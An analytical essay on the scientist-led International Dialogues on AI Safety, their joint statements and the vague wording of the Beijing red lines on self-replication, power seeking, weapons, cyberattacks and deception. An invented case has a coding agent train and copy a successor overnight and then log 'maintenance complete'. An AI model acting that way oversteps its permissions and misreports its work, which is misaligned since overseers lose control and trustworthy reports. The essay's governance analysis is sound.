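# Joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists as a way of setting AI red lines

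## The dialogues and how their statements are written

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which senior AI scientists from China and Western countries discuss the technology's extreme risks and sign a joint statement about them. Four scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group has met five times, first near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Its best-known statement, from the Beijing meeting in March 2024, lists five red lines that no AI system should cross.

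Supporters usually cite the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War as a precedent. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons, and in 1957 about thirty scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says the conferences that followed contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and presents the AI dialogues as a similar effort. Gardels is a sympathetic source, having co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The signatories also made a similar comparison near the start of the Beijing text, the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

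### Terms

A red line is something an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. One example from Beijing, reported by the Financial Times and reposted by Today in the Markets, is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A behavioural red line covers only what a system does, such as breaking into computer systems (World Economic Forum, 2025).

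A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a duty. In London in 2026, for example, the scientists asked governments and developers to set levels of cyberattack skill above which a developer must test a model before release and, where warranted, delay it. A company may build a system above a capability threshold if it fulfills the duty, whereas crossing a red line is never acceptable. At the Oxford meeting, the scientists wanted any system that crosses a red line to be shut down immediately, together with all its copies. In Venice they added early-warning thresholds, which are lower levels of ability that a model reaches before it reaches a red line.

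A consensus statement is a short text that every signatory accepts as a whole, with no recorded vote. One example is the Venice statement of September 2024, which 31 people signed.

In a track two dialogue, people who do not speak for their governments discuss a matter between states. In October 2025, for example, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met for four days in Beijing for the U.S.-China digital economy dialogue, which produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish track two from "track 1.5" talks, which are also unofficial but include some government officials. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) class the AI safety dialogues as track two. Unlike the digital economy talks, which bring together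 two national delegations, the AI dialogues produce statements that scientists sign as individuals, and many of them work in neither the United States nor China.

### The five meetings

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Theme | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks in general, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit | 19 |
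| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development | 24 |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; how to enforce the red lines | 31 |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control | 32 |
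| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | No number in Tsinghua's reports |

Sources give different dates for some of these meetings. For Oxford, the series' own site, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has 31 October 2023, the day the statement came out. A press release of the same date, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), puts the meeting "earlier this month", and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 18–20 October. Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, confusing it with the government summit that followed a few days later. For Venice, the site has 5–8 September,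 while *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), from FAR.AI, the research non-profit that then housed the organisers, has 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, which fits the later start.

The signatory counts come from the lists of names on the series' site and are accurate to within one or two. FAR.AI's copy of the lists, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, has one extra name for Oxford, one for Beijing and two for Venice. The shorter Oxford list matches the original press release. The longer Venice list may be right, because one of its two extra names is Ya-Qin Zhang, a convener of the meeting whom the organisers quoted in their announcement.

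Each theme grew out of an earlier one. At Oxford the scientists asked for "clear red lines" without listing any. In Beijing they drew up a list, and in Venice they considered how to enforce it. In Shanghai they focused on one danger from the list, deception, and on evidence that current systems already deceive. The London statement contains no red lines. It uses capability thresholds, access controls and testing, and is more about what people might do with AI than what AI might do by itself.

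### From invitation to publication

The four founders convene the meetings, and the Safe AI Forum organises them. FAR.AI ran the Oxford event, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the event, then founded the Forum as a project inside FAR.AI, and it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum works with one or two partner institutions for each meeting and accepts no money from corporate AI labs. The source of funding may affect a dialogue's credibility. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) notes that the Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics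 saw as biased towards communism.

Heide, one of those three authors, is the same Fynn Heide, and their handbook for organisers is the closest thing in print to an insider's account. They published it on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement, and based it on the history of Pugwash and similar events, the literature on track two talks and their own reasoning. They acknowledged that they had limited experience with safety dialogues. The handbook therefore shows what one of the organisers considered good practice at the start, and later meetings may have run differently. They differed at least in venue, since the handbook recommends neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, but two of the five meetings took place in China and two in England.

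Who is invited, and who chooses them, is not public. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick people who will engage constructively, are well connected to the groups the talks should influence, and can look beyond official positions. They also wanted a mix of hawkish and dovish views about the other country. Choosing people this way decides much of the outcome in advance, since someone who thinks the extreme risks of AI are a fantasy is unlikely to be invited.

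Themes are also chosen in private, but some of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Guest and colleagues suggested keeping military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, away from the centre of discussion, because people tend to treat national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Guest and Williams considered which subjects participants could discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or revealing how capable their own country's systems are. They put agreement on red lines among the low-risk subjects. That suits a meeting of company staff and state-funded researchers from rival countries, who can agree, without describing any model, that a system must not copy itself. Cyberattacks made up half of the London agenda, but the scientists there wrote only about attacks by non-state actors, which Washington and Beijing can both regard as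 a common threat.

The talks are private. On the first day in Beijing, scientists presented their research agendas and discussed possible forms of regulation. The sessions in Venice covered early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. The handbook recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Bengio told the Financial Times that red lines were "a core focus" in Beijing, and participants' published remarks are rarely more specific.

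The scientists draft their statements quickly. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) places the discussion, the five prohibitions and the measures to uphold them all on the first day of the Beijing meeting. Given how much that is for one day, somebody probably arrived with a draft, though the organisers have not said so. In Venice the scientists spent the first half of the event on the text. In London they drafted and signed their statement within the three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Oxford statement was not released until eleven days after the meeting ended, and FAR.AI posted its Beijing announcement six days after that meeting closed. It is unknown whether anyone changed the texts in those intervals.

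In these accounts, the organisers do not name who drafts the statement, explain how the group settles objections, or say whether anyone declined to sign. The dialogues have no published rules of procedure, unlike the UN climate panel, where governments approve the summaries line by line. The handbook offers only general advice. When the whole group is stuck, organisers can hand the question to a smaller working group of people who talk to each other easily, and facilitators can point out where two participants are using the same word for different things. The handbook also suggests that a public summary could list the topics on which participants had not reached agreement. The Oxford and London statements list no such topics and include no reservations by individual signatories.

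Outsiders can see a few possible signs of disagreement. For example, the organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai. The laboratory co-hosted the meeting and two of its research scientists signed the statement, but Zhou is not listed as a signatory. Zhou may have objected to the statement, been unable to sign it as director, or been left off the list by mistake.

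In the Oxford press release, two of the founders asked for slightly more than the joint statement that everybody signed. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell added that developers who cannot do so may not build or deploy them. The joint statement asks for the demonstration before deployment and, for the most advanced models only, during training. Drafting by consensus did not remove every hard commitment, since the statement also calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. That figure reappeared in Venice as a target for public and private research funds.

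People who sign the same statement may also have taken part in different ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner at the University of Toronto, joined the Venice meeting remotely, according to a New York Times report that Portside reposted. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was one of the guests who joined in Venice after the scientists had worked out the text. The list of signatories doesn't distinguish either of them from the people who spent the first day arguing over the text.

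The statements are published in English and Chinese. The English version of the London statement is the original, since Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news report that reproduces both versions, labels the Chinese one an official translation. The English and Chinese versions differ in places. In the English text from Oxford, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese they believe it will. In the English, developers should satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the red lines, while in the Chinese they must prove it to gain approval. The London text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

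Most of this looks like haste, but one difference has more substance. In the English footnote from London, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI. In the Chinese footnote, they are actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to a state would therefore fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Where the versions of these two statements differ in strength, the Chinese is usually stronger, so the comparison does not support the suspicion that Chinese readers receive a softened text.

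In three of the five cases, the scientists then presented their statement to influential people. In Beijing they presented it on the second day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, and the organisers report that the officials responded enthusiastically. In Venice they presented it to policy experts and former heads of state, and in Shanghai to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. The Oxford statement was aimed at the government summit at Bletchley Park, which opened the day after its release. Tsinghua's reports on London mention no such presentation.

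### Who signs

The four lists of signatories from Oxford to Shanghai contain 106 signatures by 58 people. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Heide and FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave. The lists give people's posts but not their nationalities, so a doctoral student at ETH Zurich counts below as Swiss-based. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is listed without an employer and counts under China.

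| Where the employer is | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, or an international body | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| FAR.AI and Safe AI Forum staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| No employer given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

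Chinese scientists made up more than half of the signatories in Beijing and almost half in Shanghai, compared with about a fifth at Oxford and a third in Venice. The other signatories come overwhelmingly from North America and Britain, with a few from Singapore and continental Europe. Nobody on the four lists has a main post in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan, so the organisers' usual phrase, "scientists from around the world", overstates their geographic range.

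| Main post | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 15 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Think tank, foundation or safety organisation | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Public body or standards organisation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Former official, or no post given | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Most signatories are academics, and few are from companies. The four company signatories in Beijing were all Chinese: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the security firm RealAI; and Tian Suning, a telecommunications investor. (Dawn Song, who signed as a Berkeley professor, also listed her start-up.) Six months later in Venice, Sam Bowman of Anthropic became the first signatory from a leading Western lab, and he signed again in Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who runs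 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, was also on the Shanghai list, with advisory roles at xAI and Scale AI. None of the four lists includes a current employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or anyone from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The signatories' rank matters too. Zhipu, RealAI and the Shanghai start-up StepFun had founders or chief executives on the lists, while Anthropic's signatory was a member of technical staff who is also an associate professor at New York University. Whatever the signatory's rank, a signature in a track two dialogue does not bind their employer. Guest and colleagues warned organisers about this, because trust suffers when a company later does the opposite of what its participant said in the dialogue.

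The description "track two" fits the Western side better than the Chinese. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government on average, and described the Beijing Academy of AI, co-host of the Beijing meeting, as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central and municipal governments. Three of its present or former leaders signed the Beijing statement. Two signatories in Shanghai came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Singapore is similar. An assistant chief executive of its media and technology regulator and the head of its AI safety institute both signed in Venice. Because of these government ties, a Chinese signature is probably better evidence of what officials in Beijing will tolerate than an American professor's signature is of what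 officials in Washington will. The ties may also limit what Chinese participants can say, as the handbook notes, and so what they can put in a text.

Staff of the hosts, the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, also sign the statements (two people at Oxford, two in Beijing, five in Venice and four in Shanghai), as do people from the partner institutions. Eight of the 32 Shanghai signatories worked for the Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which were hosting the event. The lists give every affiliation, and the statements get most of their authority from a few very famous signatories. But the number of signatories is a poor measure of independent support, and it grew from 19 to 32 partly because the organisation that runs the meetings grew.

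## What the red lines say, and why the wording is broad

The five red lines take up 118 words of the Beijing statement from International Dialogues on AI Safety. In the rest, the signatories explain why they want limits and how governments might enforce them. They call the list "non-exhaustive" and promise to build on it at later meetings. They also ask researchers to turn each line into a test with a stated pass mark before any system has a real chance of crossing it. No later meeting has published a longer list, so people still argue about this one.

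### The five lines

| Line | What no AI system may do or be able to do | Ability or action | Words that leave room for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally capable system, without a person's approval and help | Ability | "explicit", "similar" |
| Power seeking | Gain more power and influence than it should have | Action | "unduly" |
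| Assisting weapon development | Make people much better at designing weapons of mass destruction; break the weapons conventions, or help people break them | Effect on what people can do | "substantially", "actors" |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | Ability | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Keep its designers or regulators mistaken about whether it might cross one of the other four lines | Ability | "consistently" |

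All five lines have an AI system as their grammatical subject. None of them forbids governments, companies or users from doing anything, although the signatories add further down that developers must demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) separates harmful uses by people from harmful autonomous behaviour by systems, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also covers both. The Beijing list mentions misuse by people only in the weapons line.

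Red lines on abilities work differently in practice from red lines on actions. A system can cross an ability line without ever misbehaving, so the developer has to show in advance that the system lacks the ability. Under an action line, the system may have the ability as long as it never uses it, and somebody has to notice if it does.

Summaries of the statement tend to lose this distinction. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says the scientists want to prohibit developing systems that "can" seek power, but the red line itself covers only actions. The copy of the Venice statement that Gardels ran in the magazine Noema includes the same description in square brackets. Almost any capable agent could do something to gain influence, so a ban on the ability would rule out far more systems than a ban on the action.

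**Replication or improvement.** This line rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and the signatories extend it to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Silence is not explicit approval, but a manager could explicitly approve one training run, a month of them, or any the system chooses. Read literally, "approval and assistance" means a person must both approve and help, so a system that can build its successor alone has crossed the line even if it has full permission.

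A model's ability to copy itself also depends on its surroundings, because a model that can do so from a server where it has the passwords cannot do so from a locked one. A developer can therefore comply by locking the server if "AI system" means the model together with its security controls, but not if it means the model alone.

**Power seeking.** The full red line is "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The signatories don't say how much power a system is due, which makes "unduly" hard to apply. For example, a trading program that makes a profit has more money to trade with the next day, but few people would call that power seeking until the sums became very large.

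The word "its" narrows the line. A system that helps its owner take control of an institution, at the owner's request, gains nothing for itself and so does not cross the line. The Oxford signatories had warned of this danger five months earlier, in the text released by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which said that even aligned systems could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". No line in the Beijing list covers it. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Beijing statement, later wrote *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* with Guan and two other co-authors. The paper proposes filling this gap with a separate line against helping anyone to control, manipulate or spy on whole populations without their consent.

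**Weapon development.** Under this line, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction ...". It is unclear who might do the violating. The line could mean that a system must not make people substantially better at breaking the treaties, or that the system must not break them itself. Zeng and colleagues paraphrase it in the first way, as a bar on enhancing people's ability to develop such weapons or violate conventions. The news site Silicon UK reported it in the second way, including breaking a convention among the things that no system should be able to do.

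The comma suggests that the clause about violating the conventions refers to the AI system, but the meaning suggests that it refers to people, since the conventions bind states and software cannot be a party to them. The difference matters because "design" is narrow. Someone who already has a recipe for a nerve agent and wants help producing it is not designing anything. The conventions also prohibit production and stockpiling, so the clause covers that kind of help if it refers to people. If it refers to the system, the help probably falls outside both halves of the red line.

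The word "design" is narrow, but "actors" is broad enough to include governments. The United States and China both have laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and an AI system that substantially helped either country's laboratories would cross the line as written. It seems unlikely that all 24 signatories intended this.

**Cyberattacks.** This line rules out any system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It does not cover a criminal who uses a model to find a weakness and then directs the attack step by step, because the system is not acting autonomously. More capable agents need less direction, and the signatories do not say how little direction makes an attack autonomous. Whether a loss is "serious" depends on the victim, since a sum that would close a small clinic is trivial to a large bank. Judging "equivalent harm"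 means putting a monetary value on harms such as a hospital losing its computers for a day.

The line also applies to an ability regardless of who uses it, a problem that better adjectives would not solve. Security teams use the ability to break into computers to find weaknesses in their own, so a system used only by defenders would cross the line just as one used by criminals would.

**Deception.** A system crosses this line if it can "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross any of the four preceding lines. A chatbot that lies to customers about refunds does not cross it, however often it lies, and neither does one that misleads only the public about its own abilities.

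The definition of deception carries over every ambiguity in the earlier red lines. Two people who disagree about what "unduly" means will also disagree about whether a system misled them about power seeking. The verb "cause" adds another ambiguity because it does not require intent. A model that does badly on a test because of poor instructions leaves its testers with a false belief about its abilities, though few people would call that deception.

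Zeng and colleagues combine deception and power seeking into one red line, that an AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight. They put it first because people cannot enforce any other limit on a system that misleads them. They call the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why these five belong together, but they accept that the statement was an initial step.

The Chinese version has a different title, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", with no mention of red lines. The sentence about the Cold War that the organisers display in both languages on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website uses "coordination" in English and the ordinary word for cooperation in Chinese. Someone who read only the title and that sentence in Chinese would not learn that the scientists had proposed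 any prohibitions.

Later coverage in China could also mislead. Four of the five lines in the Beijing statement are about what a system does, or could do, by itself, but *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu Yu, 2025), a report for the news site Huanqiu, describes the statement as a call to put a *jingu zhou* on AI so that people do not misuse it. A *jingu zhou* is the spell that tightens the band around the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*.

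### A coding agent's night

An invented case makes the disagreements easier to see. A software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. In March a manager gives it an account on the company's machines and written permission to "keep improving our tools". One night in June the agent trains a successor to the model it runs on, finds that it does better on the company's coding tests, and copies the successor to a second server. The next morning the log reads "maintenance complete".

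The replication line is the most obvious one to apply, but two careful readers could reach opposite conclusions. A strict reader will argue that permission to improve tools in March is not explicit approval of a successor in June, and that nobody assisted. A more lenient reader will reply that the manager approved in writing, and that the company assisted by supplying the machines, data and account.

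They can also disagree about the date. Because the line concerns an ability, the strict reader may hold that the agent crossed it in March, when it got the account, and that the night in June only made this visible. The lenient reader can reply that the agent needed the account, so the episode does not prove that it could have done anything without approval.

Whether the agent crossed the red line on power seeking depends on its use of the second server. If it put the successor there as a backup, on a machine the company had set aside for backups, it gained no real power. If it took over an idle machine that nobody had mentioned, it now has more computing power than anyone gave it. But one server is a small gain, and readers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the agent increased its power "unduly".

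The weapons line should cause little argument, since the agent has not helped anybody to design or make a weapon. It has not attacked anyone either, but the cyberattack line is about ability, and the successor is a better programmer than the model that trained it. Nobody has tested whether it can break into computers. The strict reader can point out that the signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which would mean that the company is at fault for using an untested system, whatever the system can do.

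The log entry might count as deception. A single entry is not enough to show that the agent "consistently" misled its designers, but suppose it had written the same thing after twenty such nights, and its designers had believed throughout that it could not train a successor. The strict reader would say that it had crossed the deception line. The lenient reader, who thinks the manager's permission made the training acceptable, would say that the log was merely uninformative, because it hid nothing that a red line forbids. Whether the agent crossed two of the five lines therefore depends on whether the permission given in March made the training acceptable.

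### Why agreement favours broad words

Silicon UK quoted one signatory, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, as finding "remarkable agreement" in Beijing about the lines that humanity must never cross. But the two readers of the coding agent's log could both have sincerely signed the statement, because a broad word lets people agree on a sentence before they agree on which cases it covers.

A simple model with invented probabilities illustrates why drafters who need everyone's signature would choose broad wording. Suppose somebody proposes adding a specific clause, such as a sum of money above which a loss is serious. Each of the *n* signatories accepts it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is then *pⁿ*. With 24 signatories, as in Beijing, the chances are as follows.

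| Chance that each person accepts a clause | Chance that all 24 accept one clause | Chance that all 24 accept five such clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 30% |
| 97% | 48% | 3% |
| 90% | 8% | less than 0.001% |

Even a clause that 97% of such people would accept fails about half the time. To have a 90% chance of getting it through, the drafters would need each person to be about 99.6% likely to accept it. They can get closer to that level by replacing the sum of money with the word "serious", which each signatory can interpret for themselves. The last column roughly shows what would happen if they tried to add one specific clause to each of the five lines and keep all five clauses.

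The model leaves out several things, and most of them make agreement easier than the table suggests. The signatories' opinions are not independent, since the organisers choose whom to invite and many of the guests know each other and share opinions. If all 24 thought alike, a clause with a 97% chance of pleasing one would have a 97% chance of pleasing them all, so the true chance of agreement for that row lies between 48% and 97%.

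People also change their minds in discussion, and drafters can reword a clause after an objection instead of dropping it. Some version of the clause is then more likely to survive, but not necessarily the specific one. When a meeting has a day to finish its text, the quickest way to satisfy an objector is often to remove a number.

People also sign a whole text, and may accept a clause they would have voted against on its own. Some evidence suggests this happened in Beijing, where the signatories repeated the Oxford demand that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety. In remarks published about two weeks later, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supported at least 10 or 15%. Concordia AI notes that the public position of Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of the dialogues, also fell short of a third. Both had signed the statement,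 and may have seen the higher figure as a starting point for negotiation or accepted it for the sake of the rest.

The one-third figure also fits the model poorly because it is specific and demanding, yet the signatories agreed to it. Its earlier appearance at Oxford must have helped. The numbers missing from the red lines are also harder to set. Anyone can form an opinion about a budget share, but a threshold for dangerous cyberattack skill requires tests that were still immature in March 2024. The signatories themselves asked for those tests, which suggests that they left some of the wording vague because they were deliberately postponing the details.

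The statement did not bind any signatory's employer. Concordia AI notes that the signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance had not previously expressed major concerns about the risks of the most advanced systems. A broad, non-binding text is also easier for such newcomers to sign. They might have objected to a precise clause, even in a non-binding text, because journalists could then check their companies' conduct against it.

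The need for unanimity cannot fully explain the broad wording, because people who do not need it also write broadly. Zeng and colleagues, a group of only four, based their list on a theory of how AI disasters unfold, yet one of their lines bans independent research into "non-humanity-beneficial technologies", which is vaguer than anything in the Beijing text. They attach a note on "further refinements needed" to each line, and admit in one note that any set of formal rules has grey areas. Their list suggests that the main difficulty is writing precise rules about this subject, and that requiring unanimity adds to it.

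Dropping the consensus rule seems to widen the choice of topics. Participants in the Athens workshop for The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) did not have to agree on a list. The organisers included ideas that gathered "notable support" and stated that these did not represent full consensus. The resulting seven areas include loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, as in Beijing, but also autonomous weapons, children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights. Chinese and Western scientists would find it hard to agree on some of these, particularly autonomous weapons, which involve the current work of both governments' armed forces. The two meetings also had different participants and purposes, so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

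### How the wording changed after Beijing

The Beijing signatories outlined how to enforce their lines. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. They also wanted countries to give market access only to those whose regulations met a global standard, as judged by an international audit. In Venice six months later, the scientists kept the five lines unchanged and expanded on the enforcement proposals.

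IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces early-warning thresholds and safety cases, which were not in the Beijing statement. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use. The Venice signatories ask for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and they compare this to normal practice in other industries where failures can kill people. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if it operated outside the conditions it was designed for.

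Under the Beijing list, a system either has or has not crossed a line, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late. The early warning eases this problem but does not clarify what the lines mean. A threshold for coming close to "unduly" is no clearer than "unduly", and the signatories acknowledge that they need "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". A writer at Futurism found the signatories clear about what needs to be done but "relatively vague" about the risks.

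In the Venice text, developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines. States "should" require regular testing and outside audits. For a model above an early-warning threshold, states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. The demands become weaker as they become more specific, as one would expect if people had objected to the specific ones. In the case of the coding agent, the weakest demand would have mattered most. If the agent's model was above the threshold, the company would have needed the experts' approval before any training run in June.

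The Venice statement also asks states to "carve out" safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The Chinese account, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), describes this as making AI safety a core area of academic and technical cooperation, but its summary of the point doesn't mention the competition. The journalist may only have shortened the point, since this is a news item and not a translation.

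According to the organisers' summary on International Dialogues on AI Safety, the scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. *Special Edition* (2025), published by Concordia AI, whose chief executive was among the signatories, describes these as behavioural red lines. Of the earlier Beijing red lines, only the one on power seeking was behavioural.

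A behavioural line is easier to check, since someone can look at a log to see whether an agent copied a model to a second server, without having to determine what the agent could have done elsewhere. The drawback is that this evidence appears only when an agent crosses the line. The signatories partly made up for this by also asking for rigorous safety evaluations before release, monitoring before and after release, and research into systems that are safe by design.

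Concordia AI observes that the statements before Shanghai treated the risks as lying mostly in the future. The Shanghai statement emphasised that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and cited examples and case studies. Propensity, unlike ability or action, means that a system tends to do something when it has the chance. The Beijing statement came close to this idea only in its deception line, with the word "likelihood". The Shanghai signatories did not declare that a Beijing line had been crossed. The deception line concerns systems that consistently mislead their designers about the other four lines, which is not the same as undermining safety efforts. Gu Yu's Chinese report is a little more cautious, presenting deception by existing systems as the evidence and loss of control as an inference about future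 ones.

The London statement of April 2026 has no prohibitions like those in the Beijing statement. In the text reproduced by Tsinghua University, the scientists forecast that within a year non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They want a "legal compact", rather than voluntary commitments alone, to set thresholds for cyberattack capability and requirements for testing and delay. They add that a delay need not be permanent, and that it matters most for models whose weights the developer publishes, since nobody can recall published weights.

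In 2024, the Beijing signatories said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, the London signatories write that some systems can already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. They propose managing access to such systems. Vetted defenders would get a model early, so that they could repair weaknesses before others found them, and everyone else would have to prove their identity to use the most dangerous functions. The London signatories do not mention that this conflicts with the Beijing line, under which a model that could attack without supervision should not exist, even for defenders.

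The word "actors" in the Beijing red line on weapons could include governments. The London version covers only non-state actors, which avoids the awkward question about nuclear laboratories but also leaves states with no limit on what they do with AI.

Some of the London demands are among the most concrete in the series. The scientists call for mandatory, internationally coordinated screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They also propose tiers of oversight for AI's biological abilities, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. Screening already has a basis in national rules, which probably made it easier to agree on. There was less to build on for cyberattacks, and the scientists left governments and developers to set a threshold together.

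The form of the legal compact is also left open. It could be a treaty between states, a set of national laws, or contracts between governments and companies, though the Chinese term, *falü qiyue*, suggests a contract. The two versions also differ on probability, with the Chinese sometimes stronger than the English and sometimes weaker. The English describes some damage from cyberattacks as "likely", while the Chinese describes it as hard to avoid. Near the end, the English describes significant damage in the coming year as "likely", but the Chinese says only that it may happen.

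## The view that broad agreement should come first

The founders of the dialogues want scientists and governments to agree on limits now, even if the wording is loose, because nobody knows how much time there is to improve it. Around the time of the Beijing meeting, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024), Bengio warned that scientists do not know how to make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people) safe, and wanted work on "both scientific and political solutions" to start "right now". Russell and Yao took a similar position in Beijing by signing the International Dialogues on AI Safety statement, which proposed red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". The organisers' stated aim, in the Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, is to reduce catastrophic risks through "shared understanding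 and collaboration among key global actors".

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gave a fuller version of the argument at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments in May 2024. In remarks published by Concordia AI, Tse argued that because the pace of AI progress is uncertain and the stakes are very high, governments should apply the precautionary principle and act before they have proof of harm. Tse wanted them to agree on red lines, build a network of testers covering the main centres of AI development, and settle in advance what happens if a system crosses a risk threshold. Agreeing on red lines first makes sense, since testers have to know what they are looking for. Tse did ask for "concrete" red lines, so on this view loose wording is a drawback of moving early.

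### A point to converge on

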